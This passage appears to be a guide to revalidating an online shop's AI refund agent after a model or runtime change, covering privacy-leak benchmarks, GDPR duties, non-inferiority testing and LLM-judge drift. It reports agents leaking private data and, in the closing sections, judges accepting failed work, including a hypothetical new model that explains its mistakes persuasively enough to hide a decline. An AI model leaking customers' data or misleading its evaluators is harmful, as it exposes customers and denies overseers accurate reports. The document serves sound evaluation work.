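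*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most useful comparison for substitutions. It tested 12 combinations of model and runtime on 936 tasks, five times each. The tasks used applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent told the hiring manager about a sensitive background check. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one leak for some combinations.

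| Model | Runtime | First run | Any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google ADK | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

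Replacing Opus 5 with Kimi K3 in OpenClaw doubled the leak rate. Changing only the runtime changed the rate by 11 points for Opus 5 and 8 points for GPT-6 Astra. The leak rates of the two Gemini models differed by less than the margin of error, so these results provide no evidence that Google's October redirect from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made leaks more common. All 12 combinations completed at least 93% of the tasks, and a test of task success would not have revealed any of these differences.

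The leak rates are much higher than an operator should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, though they never asked for the private facts. They then kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked. This selection might also make OpenClaw look worse than other runtimes, although GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own software.

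The agents protected obvious secrets better than everyday details. On average, they leaked 17% of credit-card details but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. A shop that tested its new model only with card numbers could miss most leaks.

As with forbidden tool calls, an agent may leak less only because it does less of the task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a shopping list that also contained personal items. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 18.8%, but GPT-5.4 refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests, compared with 1.7% for Opus. Among the requests each model attempted, the leak rate was about 14% for Opus and 32% for GPT-5.4. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of office workflows, DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the fewest cases (15.8%) but passed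 on only 53% of the information that recipients needed.

An operator also cannot rely on a public ranking, because the order of the models can change with the test cases. Hu and colleagues tested nine models in one runtime on two sets of business workflows. On the 1,150 cases they wrote themselves, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest over-disclosure rate, at 16.5%. On the 1,000 cases they adapted from other benchmarks, it had the second-highest rate, at 15.2%, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest.

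Fine-tuning the new model creates a further risk. A shop that loses its old fine-tuned model may train the replacement on its own support conversations. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 real customer-support examples that contained no deliberate privacy violations. The models' scores on the PrivacyLens test fell by 17% and 19%, while their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%. Training on school mathematics had almost no effect on privacy. These models are old, but the result is a reason to run privacy tests after fine-tuning, even if the base model passed them.

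### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the leaks were concentrated in notes that agents wrote for other people. The over-disclosure rate was 51% for support tickets and 35% for handoffs between teams. More than 80% of the message, description and work-note fields the agents filled in contained at least one fact the recipient shouldn't have had. In one medical case, GPT-5.5 kept the patient's details separate during registration and treatment, then put the name, phone number, symptom and part of the card number into a summary for administrative staff.

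The refund agent writes similar texts when it asks a supervisor for approval or adds delivery notes for the courier. The shop could code the courier's tool to accept only an order number and an address, but if the new courier's booking form also has a notes field, the agent can put the phone number there.

A new runtime may also divide the work among several agents that exchange messages. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five models from the GPT-4o generation. Final answers leaked private data in 43.2% of runs with a single agent and 27.2% with a team, so the team would have looked safer in a test of the answers alone. But private data also leaked into the shared memory in 46.7% of the team's runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. The paper's standard is strict, counting unnecessary data in an internal message as a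 leak even if no outsider sees them. For the shop, the harm depends on who can read the messages and how long they remain in memory.

Private data can also leak through web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that required both private company documents and the web. A second model saw only the agents' search queries and tried to work out what the documents contained. It could combine queries that revealed little on their own. For example, two searches about a retailer's growth in online traffic, followed by one that mentioned 15%, could reveal the growth rate. If the shop's new runtime includes a search tool that the old one lacked, customers' details could reach a search company that appears nowhere in the refund workflow.

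There is less evidence on logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues built checks for logs and tool inputs into their software but measured leaks on a large scale only in answers, messages and memory. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists logs as a privacy risk when they keep sensitive prompts or outputs for longer than the rules allow. A new runtime that records full conversations by default could create this problem.

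### Do privacy instructions carry over to a new model?

Privacy instructions often help, but by very different amounts on different models, as with the safety reminders in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. Zharmagambetov and colleagues added an instruction with worked examples, which cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 36% to 9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 12% to 6%. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o would have tripled the leak rate without the instruction, but raised it by only about 2 points with it.

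Goel and Gurevych tested three instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With these instructions, the average leak rate on attempted requests fell from 52% to between 16% and 19%, and the agents completed more tasks. DeepSeek still leaked on 29% of attempted requests when told to name the recipient and what was appropriate for them before writing. A separate filter model that edited the agents' drafts also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that the completion rate fell from 63% to 23%.

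Gurung and colleagues, however, found that a privacy instruction greatly reduced leaks for Gemma4-31B but had little effect on StepFun-3.5-Flash. With Qwen3-4B, it worked mainly by making the agent search less, and the wording of the remaining searches changed little. In *AgentSocialBench* (2026), privacy instructions reduced leaks in one type of scenario and increased them in two others.

### Where the data go

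The hosting provider receives everything the runtime puts into the model's input, including the phone number that the agent correctly withholds from the courier. Even an agent that never leaks customers' data therefore sends it to at least one other company, and a new host may handle that data differently. The table compares two invented hosts that run the same model.

| What can change | Where to look | Old host | New host |
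|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Processing contract, account settings | Deletes inputs after replying | Keeps them for 30 days |
| Use for training | Terms of service, account settings | Never | Unless the customer opts out |
| Storage region | Region settings, transfer terms | EU only | EU, with overflow to the US |
| Subcontractors | Published list of subprocessors | Two | Seven, including a support firm |
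| Staff access | Security documents, audit reports | With the customer's approval | To investigate suspected misuse |

The shop should check its own account settings as well as the documents. A host may offer immediate deletion only to customers who request it, and a setting from the old account won't carry over to the new one.

The same questions apply to new runtimes and tools, and to backup services. A runtime on the shop's own servers may still send error reports to its developer, and a new courier may keep addresses longer than the old one did. Failover like Salesforce's can send customers' data to a second company that normally handles no traffic.

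### What the GDPR requires

If the shop serves customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most of these changes. The shop is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A host that handles the data on the shop's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 sets out the conditions for using one:

- The shop may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection.
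- A binding contract must state the purpose and duration of the processing and the types of data. The processor may act only on the shop's documented instructions, including on transfers outside the EU.
- The processor must keep the data secure and confidential, and must give the shop the information it needs to check compliance, including through audits.
- The processor may not bring in a subcontractor without the shop's written authorization. If the shop has given a general authorization, the processor must announce additions and replacements so that the shop can object.
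- When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the shop chooses, unless the law requires it to keep them.

The shop therefore needs a contract with any new or backup host before sending it customer data. After the switch, the shop should tell the old host what to do with stored conversations and fine-tuning data. Moving to another model on the same host may not require a new contract if the existing one covers that model and the data take the same route. A payment company or courier may itself be a controller. Article 28 doesn't apply to data that the shop passes to another controller, but the shop still needs a legal basis for sharing them.

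The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, its risks and the safeguards, when the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(11), the controller must, where necessary, review whether the processing still follows the assessment, at least when the risk changes. This is closer to the weak view of revalidation than the strong one, because a substitution that leaves the risk unchanged doesn't trigger a review by itself. But the shop can't tell whether the risk has changed without comparing the agent's disclosures and the data's route before and after the substitution. Neither article sets an acceptable leak rate or specifies how to test an agent.

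### Testing the refund agent

The shop can compare the old and new configurations using fake customers whose details appear nowhere else, so that it can trace each detail with a text search. One customer might be "Marta Quillfeather", who has her own order number, address and phone number, and whose message mentions that she bought the lamp after eye surgery. Because the customers are fake, a failed test exposes no real customer's data.

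Before running anything, the shop decides who may receive what:

| Marked fact | Payment tool | Courier's tool | Supervisor | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund amount | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Phone number | No | No | No | No |
| Eye surgery | No | No | No | No |

It then adds 200 such customers to a copy of its database and runs each case five times with each configuration. It uses the vendors' test systems so that no courier is sent to an invented address. In Guo and colleagues' tests, counting all five runs instead of one raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

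The shop should record all outgoing traffic at the edge of its network, because the runtime's own log may omit error reports or calls to an embedding model. It should also search the agent's memory and log files. A search for exact wording would miss a delivery note that says "customer recovering from an operation", so a person or a second model also has to look for paraphrases.

Suppose the old configuration never sends the courier a phone number and the new one does so in 6 of 1,000 runs. The constraint allows no such disclosures, so the new configuration fails. Its 0.6% rate would affect about 60 customers a month at 10,000 cases a month. If both configurations leak, the substitution didn't cause the problem, but the shop shouldn't approve either. As in the authority tests, the shop should also count the refunds and courier bookings that the agent completes.

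The shop can also use the recorded traffic to compare data flows. It lists every destination each configuration contacted, then adds the company behind each one, the data received, the retention period, the region and any subcontractors. A destination that appears only in the new configuration's list needs an explanation and, if it receives personal data on the shop's behalf, a contract. The traffic may reveal a service the vendor's documents don't mention.

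Even if the new configuration passes, the shop doesn't know whether a vendor keeps the data on its servers for too long or shares it. The only evidence is contracts, settings and audit reports. A marked email address could expose some misuse if it starts to receive advertising, but a lack of advertising proves little. If the vendor also hosts the runtime, the shop may not even see all the tool calls.

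The search for marked values can also miss facts that the agent infers. In one case from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received identical results from the same two tools. Both completed the task, but only Qwen combined the results to infer and report sensitive information about the person's dealings with the justice system. No single record stated that information, so the shop has to decide in advance which inferences to look for.

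Tests with fake customers who behave normally also don't cover messages that contain hidden instructions for the agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that later changes to prompt templates, memory policies or tool lists can reopen leaks that an operator had closed. The fake customers therefore belong in the regression suite, so that the tests can be rerun after the next change.

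## How much testing shows that the acceptance criteria still hold?

To show that a new version of the refund agent still resolves enough cases, the online shop has to decide how many ordinary cases with known correct outcomes to test it on. Suppose the old version resolves 92% of cases correctly, the acceptance criterion is 90%, and the shop hopes the new version does about as well as the old one.

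### Why finding no significant difference isn't enough

The shop tests each version on 100 cases. The old version resolves 92 correctly and the new one 86. The difference is not statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.18), but the upper 95% confidence bound on the loss is about 13 percentage points. A loss that large would mean 1,300 more wrongly resolved cases a month.

The significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the versions are equally good, and a small sample rarely provides strong evidence. An operator who approves every replacement that shows no significant difference is therefore more likely to approve a bad one after less testing.

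This mistake is common in claims about compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons, and in 71% of them the data neither showed a significant difference nor established that the models were within 2 points of each other. The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

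### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. Let $\Delta = P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}$ be the difference in success rates, and let $\varepsilon$ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the operator will accept. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \Delta \le -\varepsilon.$$

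The new version passes if the lower 95% confidence bound for the difference is above $-\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\Delta - 1.645 \times \text{SE} > -\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error. As *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out, a pass doesn't prove that the true difference is within the margin. It means that a version whose true loss equals the margin would pass only about 5% of the time.

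Suppose the shop accepts a loss of up to 3 points, or 300 more wrongly resolved cases a month. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the new version passes if both versions really succeed 92% of the time. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of cases per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2\,[P_{\text{old}}(1-P_{\text{old}})+P_{\text{new}}(1-P_{\text{new}})]}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}012.$$

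Running both versions on the same cases is more efficient. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, so the sample size depends on the share of cases on which they disagree, $p_d$. If they disagree on 8%, the shop needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2\,p_d}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 550$$

cases, or 1,100 runs in total instead of 2,024. Pairing helps because the same cases tend to be hard for both versions. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 14.7% of cases and pairing would save nothing.

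Suppose the new version breaks 24 of the 550 cases and fixes 20. The measured loss is 0.7 points, with a confidence bound of 2.7 points, so the new version passes. If it breaks 28 and fixes 16, the bound is 4.2 points and it doesn't pass, even though a conventional paired test would again find no significant difference (p ≈ 0.10).

Smaller margins quickly become expensive, because halving the margin quadruples the sample:

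| Margin | Separate samples, cases per version | Same cases for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 365 | 198 |
| 3 points | 1,012 | 550 |
| 2 points | 2,276 | 1,237 |
| 1 point | 9,101 | 4,947 |

These figures apply if the versions are equally good. With a 3-point margin, the shop would need about 1,240 paired cases if the new version were really one point worse, but only about 310 if it were one point better.

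A pilot run of perhaps 100 cases would give the shop a first estimate of the disagreement rate. The shop can't guess the rate from how hard the cases are. In Singh's data, compressed and original models typically disagreed on 14.0% of questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but on 4.8% in the harder GPQA.

### Choosing the margin

The operator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it can pick one that the new version happens to meet. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends basing it on the smallest difference that matters in practice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the results of 542 paired tasks. After correction for testing several models, two of its three non-inferiority results had p-values of 0.051, just above the 5% threshold.

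*ETA* (2026), a study of a method for speeding up agents, instead set its margin to the largest difference it measured between configurations that should have behaved identically. This prevents the researchers from adjusting the margin to suit the result, but it gives a noisier agent a wider margin. Noise determines what a test can detect, but the shop still has to make a business decision about how many wrong refunds it can afford.

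A version that drops from 92% to 89% is within the shop's 3-point margin but below its 90% acceptance criterion, so the shop has to test the criterion separately. If the new version's true rate is 92%, showing that it exceeds 90% takes about 1,300 cases at the same error rates. Without this separate test, the agent could also decline gradually from 92% to 86% over three replacements that each lose 2 points and pass a comparison with the previous version.

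### Rare, serious violations

For the authority and privacy limits, a single violation in testing is enough to reject the new version. A test without violations is harder to interpret. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

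This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for complications that haven't yet occurred in a trial. For the shop's 10,000 cases a month, it gives:

| Runs without a violation | Upper 95% bound | Violations a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

No number of runs brings the bound to zero, so the shop has to either decide how much remaining risk it will accept or enforce the limit in code.

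A clean result is still useful evidence about fairly common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is under different failure rates. Running 520 tests without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same result barely helps distinguish between those two rates.

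An operator that wants 95% confidence in several such bounds at once needs more runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% chance of error among the kinds of failure. With three kinds and a 0.1% limit for each, the shop would need 4,093 clean runs instead of 2,995, with every run checked for all three.

The old version's clean record can't easily replace these runs. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied what an assessor can conclude from confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's failure rate is known to be $p_A$ and the assessor is confident with probability $c$ that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new system could, before any testing, be as high as

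$$c\,p_A + (1-c) = 1-(1-p_A)\,c.$$

With an old failure rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives 1.1%. Almost all of that comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the formula allows for the possibility that a worse system always fails. This is very pessimistic, but it shows why an operator needs direct evidence about the new version.

### Repeated runs and replication variance

Running one case five times isn't the same as running five cases. The repeats share the same customer, order and wording, so an agent that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats, $m$ cases with $k$ runs each give about as much information on the average success rate as

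$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. The shop's privacy test had 200 fake customers with five runs each. With a correlation of 0.5, those 1,000 runs are worth about 333 independent ones. If the repeats always agreed, a test without leaks would leave an upper bound of 1.5%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent cases. Fake customers generated from a single template may also be too similar to count as separate cases.

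The steps within a case also depend on each other. *ETA* resampled whole tasks to calculate its confidence intervals, because treating each turn as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

The shop still has to run the same version more than once to measure how much its results vary before comparing versions. If two runs of the old version give different results on 6% of cases, and the old and new versions differ on 8%, most of that 8% could be noise. This noise also raises the number of cases needed. In Liu and Han's coding tests, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks. At that rate, a 3-point margin would require almost 900 paired cases.

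A single run is also a poor way to classify an individual case, as Xu and Wu's 50-run comparison showed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model to see whether it refused harmful requests. One run gave the same verdict as the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs did so 95% of the time.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds in 92% of all runs. If every case has a 92% chance of success on each attempt, only about 66% of cases will succeed five times in a row, because $0.92^5 \approx 0.66$. But if the agent always solves 92% of the cases and never solves the rest, 92% will succeed five times in a row. The average matters most for the shop's acceptance criterion, but consistency matters more for authority and privacy limits, because a customer who is refused an unapproved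 refund can ask again.

### Choosing cases that represent real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will handle. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often the system will fail. Fault-finding tests concentrate on difficult and suspicious cases. Estimating the failure rate requires an operational profile, which describes which requests occur and how often.

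The number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

The shop can include extra difficult cases as long as it weights the results by how often such cases occur. Suppose disputes make up 5% of its refunds but half of its test suite, and the new version resolves 96% of ordinary cases and 70% of disputes. The unweighted average is 83%, which would fail the criterion. The weighted rate is

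$$0.95 \times 96\% + 0.05 \times 70\% = 94.7\%.$$

The confidence interval must use the same weights. Real customer messages also make better test cases than tidy invented ones, because small changes in presentation can affect the results. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning altered an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

A clear criterion specifies the users, the unit of work, the kind of failure and the required confidence. Zhao gives a hypothetical example for an agent that answers billing questions, in which a version is acceptable only if the upper 95% bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. By the formula above, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet this criterion.

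### Separate thresholds for different risks

An average can hide a serious problem in one kind of case, so Chishti and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each risk category. For an example coding assistant, they require more than 95% of database tests to pass, 100% of outputs to follow the required format, and no security violations. A failure in any category blocks the update until someone reviews it. But they chose these thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how to calibrate them and how many runs are enough. Even if the 25 prompts in their trial had been independent and none had produced a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would have been 11%.

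Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest that an operator put a price on some errors, such as a refund issued by mistake, and weigh it against the value of the work. For severe harms without a defensible price, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability that no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding.

For the shop, the requirements might look like this:

| Category | Requirement | Cases needed |
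|---|---|---|
| All refunds | More than 90% correct | About 1,300 |
| All refunds, compared with the old version | Less than 3 points worse | 550 paired |
| Gift-card refunds, compared with the old version | Less than 5 points worse | 198 paired |
| Phone number sent to the courier | None seen, upper bound of 0.1% | 2,995 |

The gift-card figure assumes the same success and disagreement rates as for other refunds. One large set of cases could serve several rows.

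Testing more categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the shop runs independent tests for regressions in 20 categories at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Holm correction limits this risk. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

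The shop doesn't need this correction if it approves a version only when every category passes its non-inferiority test. A version that is unacceptable in one category still has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But the shop will often reject good versions this way. With ten independent categories and 80% power in each, an equally good version would pass them all only 11% of the time. Raising this to 80% with a 3-point margin would take about 1,190 paired cases per category, so the shop should reserve separate tests for the categories that matter most.

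### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines repeated runs, early stopping and recorded data in a framework for testing agents. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and goes to a person for review. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200.

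The rule for comparing two versions is weaker. A new version passes if the test finds no significant decline and had enough power to detect one of a chosen size. With 90% power to detect a 10-point loss, a version with a measured loss of 5.5 points would pass, but it would fail a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin because the upper confidence bound on its loss would be about 11 points. The rule also declares a failure only if the measured loss is at least the chosen size. If the true loss is exactly 10 points, the measured loss will be smaller about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such regressions, far more than the 10% Bhardwaj intends.

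To save runs, AgentAssay can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every run. It compares how well two success rates explain the results so far, such as an acceptable 90% and an unacceptable 80%:

$$\Lambda_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{\Pr(r_i \mid p = 0.80)}{\Pr(r_i \mid p = 0.90)},$$

where $r_i$ is the result of run $i$. Each success lowers the total by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. With error rates of 5% for rejecting a good agent and 10% for accepting a bad one, the agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails at +2.89. Twenty successes in a row are therefore enough to pass. The test is designed to distinguish 90% from 80%, and an agent at 86% could get either verdict.

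Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. Sequential testing needed 22 runs per check instead of 100. But every run in this comparison succeeded, so the test always stopped at about the earliest possible point. With the settings above, an agent that succeeds 92% of the time would need about 40 runs on average.

AgentAssay also reduces each run's trace, the record of its steps, to 14 numbers that describe features such as tool use, length, errors and cost. It then tests whether these numbers differ between versions. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail tests. The experiment contained no deliberate regressions and the success rate never fell, so the 86% doesn't show how well the method finds harmful changes.

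The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing existing traces without running the agent again. Old traces can show which tools the tests covered and whether the agent broke a rule, but they can't show what a new version will do, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking for regressions requires running it. The shop could still halve the 1,100 runs by reusing the old version's recorded results on the same 550 cases, as long as its host hasn't changed since they were recorded.

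### Can operators afford this?

Most companies may be unable to pay for so many runs each time a component changes. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5–15 per run, would cost $25,000–75,000. Some vendors replace models within months, so an operator might have to pay this several times a year.

The objection is strongest for long tasks. If a refund costs $0.20 to run, 1,100 runs cost $220 and 2,995 cost about $600. Staff time may cost more, since working out the correct results for 550 refunds takes about 46 hours at five minutes per case. The shop can reuse most of this work for the next replacement. Scoring mistakes add further uncertainty.

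Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs, but only if the operator plans it in advance. Checking an ordinary test five times and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that sets a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall error rate at 5%. On data from 206 image-and-text models, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points reduced testing by 80%. An operator can test for non-inferiority the same way, stopping when the adjusted confidence bound is above the margin. The savings will be small if the new version's true loss is close to the margin.

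Targeted cases give more information about rare violations than randomly chosen ones. Suppose unapproved refunds happen only in the shop's 200 monthly disputes over claims above $200. If the new version handles 300 independent cases of this kind without a violation, the upper bound is 1% of the disputes, or two violations a month. The shop would need about 15,000 runs with randomly chosen refunds to reach the same monthly bound. The smaller sample is enough only if the shop is right about where violations happen, so it should test some ordinary cases too.

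Targeting helps only if the tests separate acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand, Kaur calculates that one run of a test that flags 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. A test that both kinds of system fail equally often provides no evidence, however difficult it is.

A staged release uses real cases, which are representative if the shop assigns them at random. The shop could start by sending 1% of its refunds to the new version, with a supervisor approving each payment, and then increase the share. The approvals prevent most overpayments, but the agent might still send a phone number to the courier. A staged release is also slow, because 1% provides only 100 cases a month, and even at 10% the shop would need three months to collect 2,995. The old version has to remain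 available as a fallback throughout, but some vendors shut it down sooner.

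## Do the tests, judges and monitors still work with the new component?

The sample sizes above assume that the shop scores every case correctly. To do that, it needs recorded cases to rerun, checks for particular answers, alarms for unusual behaviour in live use, and often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Operators usually develop these instruments on the old version of the agent. When a component changes, the instruments can become less accurate even if nobody touches them, and a larger sample doesn't correct the resulting error.

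### A fixed judge can make different mistakes on each version

In September 2026, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether an unchanged judge is equally accurate on different agents. Li used three collections of agent runs, each with an independent record of which runs had succeeded:

| Collection | Agents | Tasks | Record of success | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35 configurations of one coding runtime | 250 software repairs | The software's own tests | 3 LLM judges |
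| τ-bench | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 155 airline and retail requests, four attempts each | Final state of the database | 4 LLM judges |
| AgentRewardBench | 4 web agents | 300 web tasks (1,106 runs) | Expert labels | 14 LLM judges and a rule-based checker |

The judges for the first two collections were GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude stopped responding partway through the coding tasks, so the main coding results come from the other three. These judges saw the problem and the agent's proposed repair, but not the tests.

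False acceptance means that a judge passes a failed run. For the median coding agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of failed repairs and the other two judges about 66%. Depending on the agent, the rate ranged from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed repairs from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding runtime, OpenHands, though on the same 250 tasks.

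The cause is unclear. One possible explanation is that agents persuade the judge to accept their work. Li tested this by also showing the judge the agent's closing message, which made no detectable difference to false acceptance.

To see how such errors affect upgrades, Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents before collecting the verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons. On average, the judges overstated the change in success rate by 2.8 points in favour of the newer agent. In eight comparisons, the judge found a significant improvement that the tests did not establish, and in three it missed a significant improvement that the tests did establish. In one upgrade, from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration to a high-effort successor, the measured success rate fell by 0.4 points, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

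Those 11 wrong decisions are weak evidence of version-dependent error by themselves, because a simulated judge with no such error disagreed with the tests even more often. The better evidence is that 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%) showed a detectable bias towards one version, compared with about 1% in the simulation.

The most serious mistake came from the customer-service tasks, which are closest to the shop's. On retail requests, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. The policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check didn't cover the rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. GPT-6 Sol may have applied the policy correctly,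 so the shop has to decide whether breaking a rule like this counts as a failure before it can tell whether a judge is wrong.

### How a biased judge can hide a decline

Suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of the refund agent's correct resolutions and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge reports

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose also that the new model resolves fewer refunds correctly than the old one but explains its mistakes more persuasively, so $f$ rises from 20% to 60% while $s$ stays at 95%. For 1,000 cases per version, the results are:

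| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly resolved | 920 | 860 |
| Correct, and accepted by the judge | 874 | 817 |
| Wrong, but accepted by the judge | 16 | 84 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 89.0% | 90.1% |

The true rate has fallen by 6 points, but the judge's scores show a gain of 1.1. These figures are invented, and none of Li's 20 coding upgrades had a significant decline that a judge could have hidden. But a model can be stronger in general and still do worse in a particular workflow, as GPT-5.6 did in Toloka's tests. Its mistakes may then be harder to recognize.

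An obvious repair is to measure $s$ and $f$ on the old version and use them to correct the new version's score. In the example, this gives

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{q_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}} - f_{\text{old}}} = \frac{0.901 - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20} \approx 93.5\%,$$

so the new version now appears better than the old one's true 92%. The correction uses an error rate that no longer applies and then magnifies the mistake by dividing it by 0.75. In Li's coding comparisons, the divisor was much smaller because the judges separated good repairs from bad ones poorly. The correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

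The shop needs to check a sample of each version's results without relying on the judge. Suppose its staff check both versions' results on the same 200 randomly chosen cases and find that the new version broke 18 and fixed 6. The measured loss is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points, which reveals the decline that the judge's scores hid. A non-inferiority test would need a larger sample.

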